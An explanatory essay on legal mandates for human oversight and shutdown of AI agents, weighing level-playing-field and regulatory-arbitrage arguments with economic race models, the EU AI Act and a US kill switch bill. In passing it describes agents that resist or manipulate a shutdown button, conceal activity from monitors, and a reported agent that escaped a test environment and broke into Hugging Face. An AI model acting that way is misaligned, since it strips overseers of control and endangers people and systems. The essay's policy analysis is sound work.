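# Human oversight mandates for AI: a level playing field or regulatory arbitrage?

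## What do oversight mandates require, and why might correctable systems need them?

An oversight mandate is a legal duty to have people supervise an AI system, or to provide a way to override it or shut it down. The European Union has put such duties into law, and official frameworks in China and Singapore contain similar ones. Supporters hope a mandate will keep firms that leave out human control to save money from gaining an advantage over firms that include it. Critics expect a mandate to push business towards places and products that the law does not cover.

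Two AI agents on sale at the end of 2025 illustrate the choice a firm faces. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks such as online shopping with little human help. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stopped at the checkout and asked its user to approve the purchase. Perplexity's Comet, an AI-driven web browser, went ahead on its own once the user had given it a task. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that users could not easily step in before Comet finished. A customer who wants the shopping done during a meeting may well prefer Comet. If enough customers do, OpenAI will lose sales by pausing at the checkout.

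A correctable AI system is one that people can supervise, override, modify and shut down without the system resisting. The idea comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015). *Corrigibility* calls an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off. It also repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, keeps any agents it creates equally open to correction, and does not deceive its programmers. A law can require a firm to install a stop button, but it is harder to design a system that won't interfere with the button.

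The competitive penalty is the profit, speed or market share that a firm loses by keeping its system correctable when rivals do not.

### Where the penalty comes from

The most obvious cost of oversight is the staff needed to read and answer the agent's requests. Oversight also causes delay, because the agent stands idle until it gets an answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that its coding agent by default asked before every file edit and command, so a user could not start a large task and walk away. The firm also cannot sell the system's work as autonomous, even when the system could do it alone. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that oversight can undercut the main reason for buying an agent. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats corrigibility as plainly desirable for now, but allows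 that it may later conflict with the wish to deploy agents autonomously.

The last source is engineering, which ranges from routine work on logs and control panels to an unsolved research problem. Soares and colleagues modelled an agent that pursues its ordinary goal until someone presses a shutdown button, and then earns a fixed reward for shutting down. If the reward is too small, the agent gains by preventing the press, and if it is too large, the agent gains by causing the press, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. Making the two outcomes equally valuable to the agent removes both incentives in the simplest case, but the researchers knew of no design that met all their requirements.

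Anthropic has published one of the few figures on the size of the penalty. In 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for most Claude Code subscribers. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action in place of the user and blocks the risky ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who used auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than those who did not. One engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* keeps three or four sessions going in parallel and checks on them when needed, which would be hard to do while approving every step. The 25% is a rough indication at best, because the users chose auto mode themselves and may already have been heavier users, a count of pull requests does not measure their value, and Anthropic sells the product.

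Even a much smaller gap could matter. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that being 10% more expensive than competitors might be prohibitive, because customers who use a model over a network can easily switch suppliers. "Alignment tax" is researchers' term for any extra cost of making an AI system behave as people intend, and the competitive penalty is closely related. The tax can also be negative. Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred models trained to follow instructions over similarly sized models without that training. Firms therefore have a commercial reason to supply some kinds of control even without a law.

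### Three duties with different costs

An approval duty requires a person to watch or approve each action, so it costs money with every use. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each, the review takes 50 minutes of paid time, and a hundred such agents would keep more than ten people busy full time. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, conclude that approving every action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of steps. They favour human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is.

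An override duty requires that a person be able to step in and disregard or reverse the system's output. One person can stand by for many systems, so the cost grows more slowly than the number of actions. Some cost remains, because the person has to follow events well enough to know when to step in, and the system's actions have to be reversible. Gardhouse and colleagues note that rolling an agent back requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may not be one after a payment is sent or a database is deleted.

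A shutdown duty requires the technical means to stop a system from running or to cut off access to it. The cost is mostly fixed. A mechanism that costs €100,000 to build adds €100 per customer for a firm with a thousand customers and ten cents for a firm with a million. The burden is therefore heavier for small firms, but it hardly affects the price of each additional use. Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop controls for 20 of their 30 agents. They found none for four agents that ran autonomously, though they relied on public documents and unannounced controls may exist. Since most of the market already meets this duty voluntarily, it is unlikely to drive much of the market away.

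Shutdown is easy only where someone still controls the off switch. A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, and users reach it over a network, so the provider can cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, so others can copy the model and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot shut it down. Even with a working switch, someone must decide when to use it. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that a switch that trips automatically needs someone to have specified the dangerous event in advance.

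These differences affect how firms are likely to react. A firm would gain a lot by avoiding a human approval requirement on a heavily used product, but little by avoiding a shutdown requirement on a hosted one.

### Two rival predictions

One prediction is that a mandate removes the penalty by creating a level playing field, in which all competitors for the same customers bear the same duty. If Comet also had to pause at the checkout, an impatient shopper would no longer have that reason to prefer it to ChatGPT Agent. Leike says that companies in a highly competitive market cannot take on a significant alignment tax unless someone enforces universal standards. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses, which are to get developers to accept the tax, for instance by coordinating them, or to reduce it. A mandate is a way to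 coordinate them by law. If the prediction holds, systems under real human control should gain market share once the rule takes effect, and total business in the territory should not fall.

Even then, the common rule removes only a firm's disadvantage relative to its competitors. Pausing at the checkout still wastes the shopper's time, and some shoppers will go back to doing the shopping themselves. Leike makes the same point about the alignment tax, which discourages adoption even where a firm has no competitors.

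The opposite prediction is that activity moves to places the rule does not cover. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, defines regulatory arbitrage as structuring an activity to exploit gaps or differences between laws. If the duty binds only some competing firms, it gives the others an advantage and leaves the careful firm inside the territory worse off than it was without the law. This can happen without bad faith, simply because a manager compares two sites and picks the cheaper one.

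Both predictions assume that firms respond to cost, but they disagree about which firms can avoid it. Much therefore depends on what the law applies to, which economic models can make precise. An origin rule binds firms according to where they develop or operate a product, so a firm can escape it by moving its laboratory. A destination rule covers everything sold or used in a territory, wherever it was made, so moving the laboratory doesn't help a firm unless it also gives up its customers there.

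### Four ways a mandate can fail

**Relocation** is arbitrage by place: testing, building or selling where the duty does not apply. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that AI developers could keep their offices where they are and send only their computing work to a laxer jurisdiction. Pollman describes how Facebook did something similar with privacy law, changing its terms of service to make its American headquarters, rather than its Irish office, responsible for the data of 1.5 billion users. Good evidence of relocation would be a shift in tests, computing work or product launches soon after a rule took effect, larger than any shift in comparable places without the rule. It would also have to exclude other causes, because a slow permit office or a tax change can drive out a firm that could have complied with the oversight duty.

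**Reclassification** is a form of arbitrage in which a firm changes its product, the product's description or its form of release so that the duty no longer applies. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, describe how this might work under the EU's AI Act. The Act's definition of an AI system requires some degree of autonomy, so a firm might add a human layer and argue that the system merely gives advice. They cite estimates that bringing a system into compliance can cost up to €400,000, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, which gives firms a motive to obey the letter of the law while dodging its purpose. They also concede that hardly anyone had documented such conduct under the Act at the time of writing, and much of their case rests on precedents from other fields. To detect reclassification, an investigator would look for products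 that do the same work as before under a new label, or for a cluster of products just outside the legal definition.

**Nominal oversight** is human supervision that meets the rule on paper but cannot change outcomes. It cannot be identified from approval rates alone. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, but they may have been inattentive, or nearly all the requests may have been harmless. Planting an error is a better test. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which one request had been replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, though the software developer Simon Willison noted that this still leaves 11%. The testers may have been careless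 because they were not working on their own code, and the result favours a feature that Anthropic was promoting. These caveats do not explain the decline over a session as easily. Claude Code users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, which suggests that people do exercise judgement when the questions are less frequent and more important.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems erodes the skills needed to supervise them, so the problem may worsen over time. Nominal oversight also prevents a mandate from leveling the playing field. If one firm pays for attentive reviewers and its rival satisfies the same law with people who just click "approve", the careful firm still has higher costs and remains at a competitive disadvantage.

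**Customer switching** requires no action by the regulated firm. Its customers move to a supplier outside the rule, such as a foreign website or an open-weight model they run themselves. Strong evidence of switching would be a shift in market share from covered to uncovered suppliers, measured among the same group of customers before and after the rule. Differences in price and quality complicate the comparison. Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He adds that the products differed in several other ways, so the safeguards may not have been the reason.

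Much of the public argument concerns only warnings that these events will happen. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage would drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight, and disputes the underlying belief that safety rules impose a prohibitive burden. A warning is weaker evidence than a move because a firm gives up almost nothing by issuing one and may win a softer law. Moving is expensive, and Pollman explains that a firm that leaves to avoid one law also loses other things it wants. California has high taxes and operating costs, yet innovative companies have stayed for its workforce, capital and other laws. Public anger can also make leaving unprofitable, and some firms find it more promising to get the law changed than to avoid it.

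A firm's threat to leave is still somewhat informative, since the firm knows its own costs better than legislators do. But if lawmakers give way and the firm stays, nobody learns whether it would have left. Few departures are therefore reassuring only where the mandate took effect at full strength and the authorities enforced it.

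## When does a common rule remove the penalty, and when does it move the activity?

Suppose two firms sell competing AI agents and split a market worth 100. Human oversight costs each of them 10. If only one firm drops it, that firm has the faster product and takes 70. Unsupervised agents also cause accidents, so each firm without oversight causes an expected loss of 8 to itself, perhaps through lawsuits, and 8 to its rival, perhaps because customers come to distrust all agents. The table gives one firm's profit for each combination of choices.

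| | Rival keeps oversight | Rival drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps oversight | 50 − 10 = 40 | 30 − 10 − 8 = 12 |
| Firm drops oversight | 70 − 8 = 62 | 50 − 8 − 8 = 34 |

A firm earns 22 more by dropping oversight, whatever its rival does (62 instead of 40 if the rival keeps oversight, 34 instead of 12 if the rival drops it). Both firms therefore drop it and earn 34 each, although they would earn 40 each if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The gain of 22 is 20 in extra sales plus 10 in saved costs, minus 8 in harm to the firm itself. The firm ignores the harm to its rival because the rival bears it.

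An oversight mandate reverses the choice if the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is above 22. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed 220, more than twice the value of the whole market. With such a fine, both firms keep oversight, neither pays a penalty, and each earns 6 more than it did without the law.

This result assumes that the firms are identical and choose only once, and that inspectors can tell real oversight from nominal oversight. It also assumes that the market stays at 100 even though supervised agents are slower. If the rule drives away customers and the market shrinks to 85, each firm earns 32.5, less than it earned with no law. The firms gain from the mandate only if the market stays above 88. The public might gain even if the firms don't, since the example leaves out harm to anyone else.

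Customers may also prefer supervised agents. If dropping oversight lost a firm 15 in sales instead of winning it 20, the firm would be 13 worse off and would keep oversight without a law. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally led those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But the provider could invest too little, because it did not receive the full benefit of its investment. Customers can reward oversight only if they can recognise it, which regulators can help them do. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) reports an earlier modelling result that safe development required users to base their trust in developers on how effective the regulators were.

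### Origin rules and the race to the bottom

If firms can move, an origin rule lets a firm develop and operate its agents abroad without oversight and still sell to the same customers. A firm leaves if moving costs less than 22. If moving costs 10, the first firm to go earns 62 − 10 = 52, and the firm that stays earns 12. The second firm does better by following, because 34 − 10 = 24 is more than 12. Both end up abroad with 24 each, less than they earned before the law, and their agents are still unsupervised. If one firm leaves and the other cannot, the one that stays earns 12, compared with the 34 it would have earned with no law.

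A tax on data centres creates a similar incentive, because it depends on where the computers are. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that firms may train and run their models in another state or country instead, and that coordination between governments would reduce this. In the example, each additional country that adopts the oversight rule leaves firms fewer places to go and so tends to raise the cost of moving.

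Governments that fear firms will leave may weaken their rules to keep them. Their neighbours then have a reason to do the same, and all of them can end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together. This race to the bottom resembles the firms' own dilemma. It can happen only if firms can move cheaply and governments believe they will, so later evidence on polluting factories and bank lending is relevant.

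### Destination rules and the Brussels effect

A destination rule changes the calculation because customers rarely move to avoid a product rule. Suppose the rule covers a share *s* of the firms' sales. Dropping oversight on the remaining sales gains a firm 22(1 − *s*), but the firm then has to build, test and support two versions of its product. If running two versions costs more than that gain, it keeps oversight everywhere. When the rule covers 60% of sales, the gain is 22 × 0.4 = 8.8. A firm applies the strict rule worldwide if running two versions would cost it 12, but splits its product if the cost is only 5.

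The formula assumes that the cost of oversight rises in proportion to sales, which roughly fits an approval duty but not a shutdown duty. A firm that has already built a shutdown mechanism for the covered market saves nothing by leaving it out elsewhere, so the 10 in saved costs disappears from the calculation and the threshold falls from 8.8 to 4.8. A shutdown duty should therefore spread abroad more easily than an approval duty, other things equal.

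Small markets have much less influence. At 5% of sales the threshold is 20.9, so almost any firm would split its product. A firm might also withdraw, because a modest one-off compliance cost could exceed the profit at stake, which is only 2 (5% of 40). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, acknowledges that the UK's limited market could expose it to "regulatory flight" and considers a Brussels effect in AI more likely than a London one. The EU has also written its AI Act partly as a destination rule. Yew and colleagues quote a recital that extends the Act to providers abroad when they intend their systems' output for use in the Union, partly to prevent circumvention.

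In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel described how strict standards can spread, a pattern he called the California effect. California set tighter limits on car emissions than the rest of the United States. Carmakers did not want to lose such a large market, and once they could build cleaner cars, they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere. Other states then adopted them. The Mercatus Center's *Gray Areas in States and Local Tech Regulation* describes New York as in effect a national financial regulator, because few financial firms can forgo doing business there.

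Vogel was mainly interested in governments that raise their standards. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, explained how EU rules can spread even if no other government acts, because firms choose to follow them worldwide. This requires five conditions. The territory needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rule must apply to something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers rather than capital. Making separate versions for separate markets must also be impractical or too expensive. In the worked example, the share *s* represents market size, the expected fine represents enforcement, and the cost of a second version represents the final condition.

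That final condition is the doubtful one for AI oversight. The provider of a hosted model could turn approval requests on for users in Paris and off for users in Dallas, perhaps with a single setting. Approval duties may therefore stay local even when a market as large as the EU imposes them. A property that comes from training, such as a system's tendency to let people shut it down, is harder to vary by market, because the firm would have to train and test another model to sell a version without it.

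### Can a strict rule make firms more competitive?

So far the rule has only redistributed a fixed cost. The economist Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can also reduce costs, because they push firms to find waste and invent better methods. Firms that adapt early may then sell their solutions abroad when other countries tighten their laws. Economists often divide this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, into a weak version, in which regulation prompts innovation, and a strong one, in which the innovation more than pays for the regulation.

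If the mandate leads engineers to cut the cost of oversight from 10 to 4, each firm earns 46 when both comply. But a firm would still gain 16 if it alone dropped oversight. Even if oversight were free, the firm would gain 12, because customers would still prefer the faster agent. Cheaper oversight alone therefore doesn't remove the need for a common rule. Innovation would also have to make supervised agents almost as convenient as unsupervised ones.

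Critics of the strong version ask why a profit-seeking firm would need a law to discover a saving. Porter's answer was that managers have limited time and information and overlook opportunities. Another possible answer for oversight tools is that no firm has much reason to pay for research into better ways to supervise agents if rivals can copy the results. A mandate creates a guaranteed market for whoever develops them.

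### Formal models of the AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race, and then avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. The teams' enmity ranges from 0, where they do not care who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

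If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is their enmity. It is zero if μ is at least *en*. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams face a 50% risk and five teams an 80% risk. Halving the enmity between the two teams reduces their risk to zero. More knowledge can make the race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. With μ = 2, two fully hostile teams face no risk if neither knows any capability, but the formulas give a risk of 33% if each knows its own capability and 42% if each also knows its rival's.

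In all these cases the most capable team wins, as it would if every team were completely safe. The teams give up safety without improving their positions, like the two firms that both drop oversight and still have half the market each. A rule that held every team to the same high safety level would remove the danger without changing the winner. Armstrong and colleagues did not model such a rule, but they suggest that teams could reduce the danger by building trust, merging projects and making agreements.

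A common rule helps the competitors only if safety is worth its cost to them. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied when it is. Safe development costs more in their model and is slower. Unsafe developers move *v* times as fast, but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to copy whoever earns more. When the race is short and the final prize dwarfs the income along the way, the outcome depends on the probability of disaster:

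- Below 1 − 1/*v*, developers as a group do better by taking the risk, and a rule against it reduces their total benefit.
- Between 1 − 1/*v* and 1 − 1/(3*v*), they would do better if all were safe, but competition leads them to be unsafe. Regulation helps here.
- Above 1 − 1/(3*v*), the danger is so great that they choose safety anyway.

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are 33% and 78%. At the lower boundary, the speed everyone gains exactly offsets the extra losses from disasters. The other boundary is higher because an unsafe developer can take the whole prize from a safe rival. In longer races, where regular income matters more than the final prize, safe developers tend to prevail, and regulators should sometimes encourage more risk.

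The worked example has the same structure. If the harm to each firm were 3 instead of 8, both firms would earn 44 without oversight and 40 with it, so the mandate would make them worse off. If the harm were above 30, neither firm would drop oversight even without a mandate. But "worse off" refers only to the competitors. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, and extending the model to setbacks shared among developers still leaves out bystanders. A mandate could cost every developer money and still be worthwhile if an accident would mainly hurt other people.

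Regulators seldom know the risk of a new technology in advance, so researchers later looked for policies that depend less on knowing it. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares penalties that slow unsafe developers with rewards that speed up safe ones. Penalties could prevent dangerous racing but could also suppress useful risk-taking when the danger was low. Rewards avoided that problem in several scenarios.

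Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model a race in which developers choose whether to sign a binding safety pledge. Only signatories who broke the pledge faced sanctions. Careful developers who had signed took precautions only when their rival had also signed. This arrangement allowed risk-taking when the danger was low, and it produced more safety than punishment alone in much of the range of conditions where regulation was needed. It worked less well when sanctions were weak, because some developers signed and then cheated. The approach also relies on the danger falling mainly on the developers themselves, whereas an oversight duty that exists to protect the public cannot simply exempt developers who decline it.

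Real people may not weigh risks as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more right away, but it raised the chance of a setback at the end, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had expected safer play at 90% than at 60% but found no difference. The rival's behaviour mattered more: an unsafe move by one player nearly doubled the odds that the other would play unsafe in the next round. Players who fell behind also took more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

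The researchers had not preregistered either pattern as a hypothesis, and the players were not companies. Still, if managers react similarly, a rule that visibly restrains their competitors could influence them more than another warning about the danger.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much one firm can achieve without a common rule. In the model, three AI labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Faster labs have a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. When the labs race, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff cuts the risk to 6%. If one lab adopts the same restraint alone, its rivals reduce their share only from 50% to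 35%, and the risk is still 57%. Acting alone achieves about 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk.

The levels are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend 50%. With a starting risk of 25%, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The model is about speed rather than human oversight, but one result matters for a mandate. When every lab had to raise its spending on safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs increased capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk fell only to 54%. A rule can put firms on equal terms in one area while they compete harder in another that it does not cover.

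Firms that compete year after year might restrain themselves without a law. In the worked example, a firm that drops oversight gains 22 in the first year, but once its rival does the same, it earns 6 less each year than if both had kept oversight. After four such years it has lost more than it gained, so two patient firms could both keep oversight. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that continually adjust their speed and risk disaster whenever the leader moves ahead of safety, which improves slowly. The firms race when the danger is low. Only restraint is stable when the danger is high, and at intermediate levels both racing and restraint are stable.

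Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide their progress for a while. If the rival in the example takes two years to notice that oversight has gone, the cheating firm gains 44, which takes eight years of lower profits to cancel out. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge increases danger, but their teams choose only once. Each team can use what it knows to calculate how many precautions to cut, but it cannot respond to a rival that cheats, as firms that watch each other over years can. This is a reason for a mandate to let competitors or inspectors see whether oversight is in place.

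### What keeps firms from leaving

In the example, a firm compares the 22 it would gain with the cost of moving. Pollman uses "bundling" for the ties to workers, investors, customers and other laws that make leaving expensive. Many cities offered Amazon generous terms when competing for its second headquarters, but it chose the areas around Washington and New York, two of the most expensive in the country. Amazon also needs sites near large cities to make its deliveries.

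Bundling is weaker when little has to move. The founders of Kazaa, a music-sharing service, faced lawsuits in the Netherlands and sold the program to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state without a copyright law. An AI developer falls between Amazon and Kazaa, because its researchers may be hard to relocate but its computing work is not. An origin rule based on where the computers are is therefore easier to escape than one based on where the staff work.

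The other limit is social licence, meaning the public's acceptance of how a company operates. Uber lost its operating licence in London in 2017. The city's transport authority cited software called Greyball, which parts of the company had used elsewhere to evade law enforcement, and a lack of corporate responsibility on public safety. Uber received a shorter licence the next year after it changed its local leadership and accepted independent supervision. It had already caused several scandals when it lost the licence, so the case doesn't show how much avoiding regulation alone would have harmed the company.

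Pollman adds that the public has to notice the conduct and object to it, and that people may tolerate it from a company whose product they like. This makes social licence a weak protection for AI oversight. Customers who enjoy a fast agent may not know or care that nobody supervises it until something goes wrong. Companies that sell only to other businesses have even less reason to fear public disapproval.

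Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst who worked for many years at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, sees the ability to leave as useful. In what he calls "innovation arbitrage", innovators move to places that treat them better, which gives governments that overregulate a reason to reconsider. The investor Marc Andreessen, in a passage Pollman quotes, proposed a similar "global arbitrage" in which one place would remove legal obstacles to drones and another would remove those to cryptocurrencies. The Mercatus Center describes Uber's transfer of its driverless cars from California to Arizona in these terms. It also concedes that having many different rules has a drawback, since Audi kept its most advanced driver-assistance system out of the United States because of legal uncertainty.

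The best argument for Thierer's view is that lawmakers cannot know in advance how dangerous a product is. If one state permits it and another does not, both can learn from the results. Pollman and Thierer both expect firms to move when the benefit exceeds the cost, but they disagree about whether society should welcome the move.

The worked example suggests that a firm's departure does not by itself show whether a mandate is excessive. When the harm to each firm is 3, the mandate leaves both firms worse off, and a firm gains 27 by dropping oversight. When the harm is 8, the mandate leaves both better off, but a firm still gains 22 by dropping oversight. If moving costs 10, firms leave under an origin rule in both cases. A government that sees them leave learns that moving cost less than they gained, but it needs evidence about accidents to know whether its rule was excessive.

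## Which laws require human oversight or shutdown of AI, and whom do they leave out?

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed oversight mandate that a large market has enacted, but its oversight duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk and do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. High-risk systems include AI for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers, grading students or policing, and AI that acts as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Neither category includes general shopping and coding agents, so the Act will not require Comet to pause at the checkout.

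### What the EU will require

The Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. When a bank buys credit-scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

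These are mostly override and shutdown duties, which cost less per use than an approval duty. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

Article 14 leaves providers a lot of discretion. They must enable oversight "as appropriate and proportionate", and they can build the controls into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Until technical standards define an adequate control, two rivals could both claim to comply while bearing very different costs.

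The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. But they can organise their own staff as they choose, and the article sets no minimum time per decision, so one employer could have a recruiter check 50 automated rejections a day and another could require 500.

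A breach of either article can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum rises to €35 million or 7% for practices that the Act bans outright.

The AI Act exempts most open-source systems and people who use AI for purely personal purposes, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. High-risk open-source systems still have to meet the oversight duty. The Act also excludes military systems, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, fall under a separate chapter, which lets the Commission restrict or recall a model but does not require a stop button.

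### Why the EU postponed its duties

The oversight duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses and a year later for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days before the first deadline and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

According to the regulation's preamble, compliance became more expensive than lawmakers had expected because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The passages on the delay do not mention firms leaving the EU, although other parts of the regulation are meant to improve competitiveness. Because the official reasons concern preparation, the postponement is weak evidence of a race to the bottom.

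The new dates also favour products already on the market. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A company that launches a recruitment system without a stop button in November 2027 could therefore compete for years with a newcomer that must include one. Software that changes often will lose this exemption sooner. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

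The regulation also narrows what counts as a safety component. It excludes AI intended only for convenience, user assistance or better performance, unless its failure would endanger people or property. The provider decides what the AI is intended for. The regulation also moves industrial machinery out of the main high-risk regime, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. The list of provisions to carry over includes Article 14 but not Article 26, which contains the duty to assign a trained overseer, so a factory that uses an AI-controlled machine may have no such duty outside ordinary workplace safety law.

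Most effects of the EU mandate are not yet observable. Anything firms have done so far was in anticipation of the duty, and they have already seen one deadline move.

### The American kill switch bill

Members of the US Congress have proposed a mandate that deals only with shutdown. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, is a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules that oblige the largest AI companies to maintain the technical ability to:

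- stop inference, which is the computing that a trained model does to produce its output
- cut off users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the department considers risky
- shut the system down entirely.

The department would have to consider a graduated approach, in which a company might first slow the system, disable one capability or move customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether such a step could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill doesn't require anyone to approve an AI system's actions or watch it work.

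Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring mechanism, and any "loss-of-control scenario" in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The last three count even if they cause no harm, so an agent that loosened its own safety restrictions without permission could qualify. After a report, the department could order any of the four actions listed above, once it had consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

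A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to reply. If it didn't reply, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout, so a company could be offline for a week before it received an answer. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The bill would fine companies up to $2 million a day for violations, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A year of fines at the lower maximum would total $730 million. That is more than the $500 million in revenue that brings a company under the bill, but only 2.4% of revenue for a company with $30 billion in revenue. The fine would probably still deter such a company, because a shutdown duty costs so little to meet. Companies that fix a minor or technical violation within 30 days would pay nothing.

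### Whom the bill would leave out

The bill covers only systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to a company only if the company operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers access through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in total from the technology in the previous calendar year.

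A dollar threshold exempts larger systems as computing gets cheaper. If an hour on an AI chip costs $2, a system reaches $100 million at 50 million chip-hours, but at $1 an hour it takes 100 million. Under the revenue test, a new company could sell a very powerful system for up to a year before the duty applied. It is also unclear whether a company must add up its revenue from successive models. If each model counts separately, one that launched in October and earned $400 million by December would be exempt for all of the following year.

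The bill does not cover a laboratory that uses a system only for its own research, because no third party has access. It also exempts companies that supply a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A company that only publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) appears to be exempt too, since it neither runs the model for customers nor offers it through a service. But the bill would cover a cloud provider that hosts the same weights and earns $500 million from them.

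The department could change these boundaries. It would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year, and consider how developers make weights available. But extending the duty to open-weight models would mean placing it on whoever hosts them or, in effect, stopping large developers from publishing them.

These exemptions probably won't attract many companies, since few would give away a model that earns $500 million a year just to avoid the duty.

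### The breach behind the bill

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the agent combined one of OpenAI's GPT models with another that the company had not yet released. The agent had escaped from a test environment where OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out complex cyberattacks. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

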